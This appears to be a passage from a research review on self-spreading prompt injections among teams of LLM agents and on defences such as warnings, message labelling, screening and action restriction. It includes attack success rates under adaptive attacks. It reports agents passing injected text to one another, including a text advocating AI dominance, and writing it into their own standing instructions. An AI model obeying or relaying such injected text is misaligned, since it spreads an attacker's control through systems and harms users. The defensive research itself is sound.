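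Results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the text was in its own instructions from the start, and it warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so general capability did not guarantee resistance. The texts had mostly evolved against Haiku, but a search aimed at Sonnet also failed.

Harmful beliefs spread less easily than harmless ones. One text advocated AI dominance over people. In a team of six coding agents, it spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or the two Claude models. Infection rates were low when the text could reach the rest of the team only through one intermediate agent.

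Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, up to March 2026. They found about 2,000 posts that looked like attempts to start such an infection, but no clear case of sustained spread from agent to agent. In most cases a few accounts wrote nearly all the posts, and activity faded soon after they stopped.

### Screening messages or restricting actions

The simplest defence that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried was a short warning in the agent's standing instructions to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. This stopped all four actions from spreading. The researchers then repeated the search against agents that had the warning, and after 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond the first recipient. This is the clearest adaptive test of a defence for such teams, but it covered only Claude Haiku 4.5 and a search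 that favours explicit requests to copy. The warning also covers only requests to pass text on, so it may not stop altered messages like those of He and colleagues.

Other defences for teams track where messages come from. Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling messages between agents, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces the spread of injected prompts. *PropGuard* (2026) trains an inspector agent to trace harmful content back through the team's exchanges and repair the damage at its source. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that teaching a model to separate instructions from data does not directly address text that an agent saves in a file and later reloads automatically.

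The best comparison of screening with restriction comes from tests on single agents. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against injections hidden in content such as emails and reviews. Some defences screen the content and remove anything that looks like an instruction. Others restrict what the agent may do, whatever it has read. Progent, for example, limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request, and ROPE allows sensitive details such as a payee only if they trace back to the user.

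The adaptive attacker had six attempts to improve each injection using a language model. Its only feedback was each attempt's success rate, and it had no information about which defence was running. The table shows success rates against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Screening | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Screening | 12.6% | 33.4% |
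| ProtectAI | Screening | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Mostly restriction | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% against Progent. Restriction was therefore more robust than screening, and it did not always reduce task completion more. PIGuard and ProtectAI lowered the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half. DRIFT lowered it by 18 percentage points on this model, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points on any model. CaMeL, which also tracks where data comes from, gave the best protection overall but lowered task completion the most on four of five models. A stronger attacker might do better against all of these defences. Ma and colleagues cite work in which attackers with full knowledge of the defence and far more computation succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

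Screening worked worst when the user let the content determine what the agent should do, for instance by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. PIGuard let through 54% of adaptive attacks on such tasks, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything. An injection in a to-do list can look like another item. Agents in a team often face the same problem, because their whole task arrives in a message from another agent. Restriction is also harder in a team, because it needs a trustworthy statement of what the user wants, which a compromised teammate may have rewritten.

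Stopping agents from writing received text into their own standing instructions does not require knowing the user's request. Papadopoulos and colleagues' infection rates of 55% and 17% suggest how much this restriction could help. At 17%, each carrier would have to meet about six other agents to keep an infection going. But the agents in that experiment chose where to save the text, so forbidding them to save it in their standing instructions could have a different effect.
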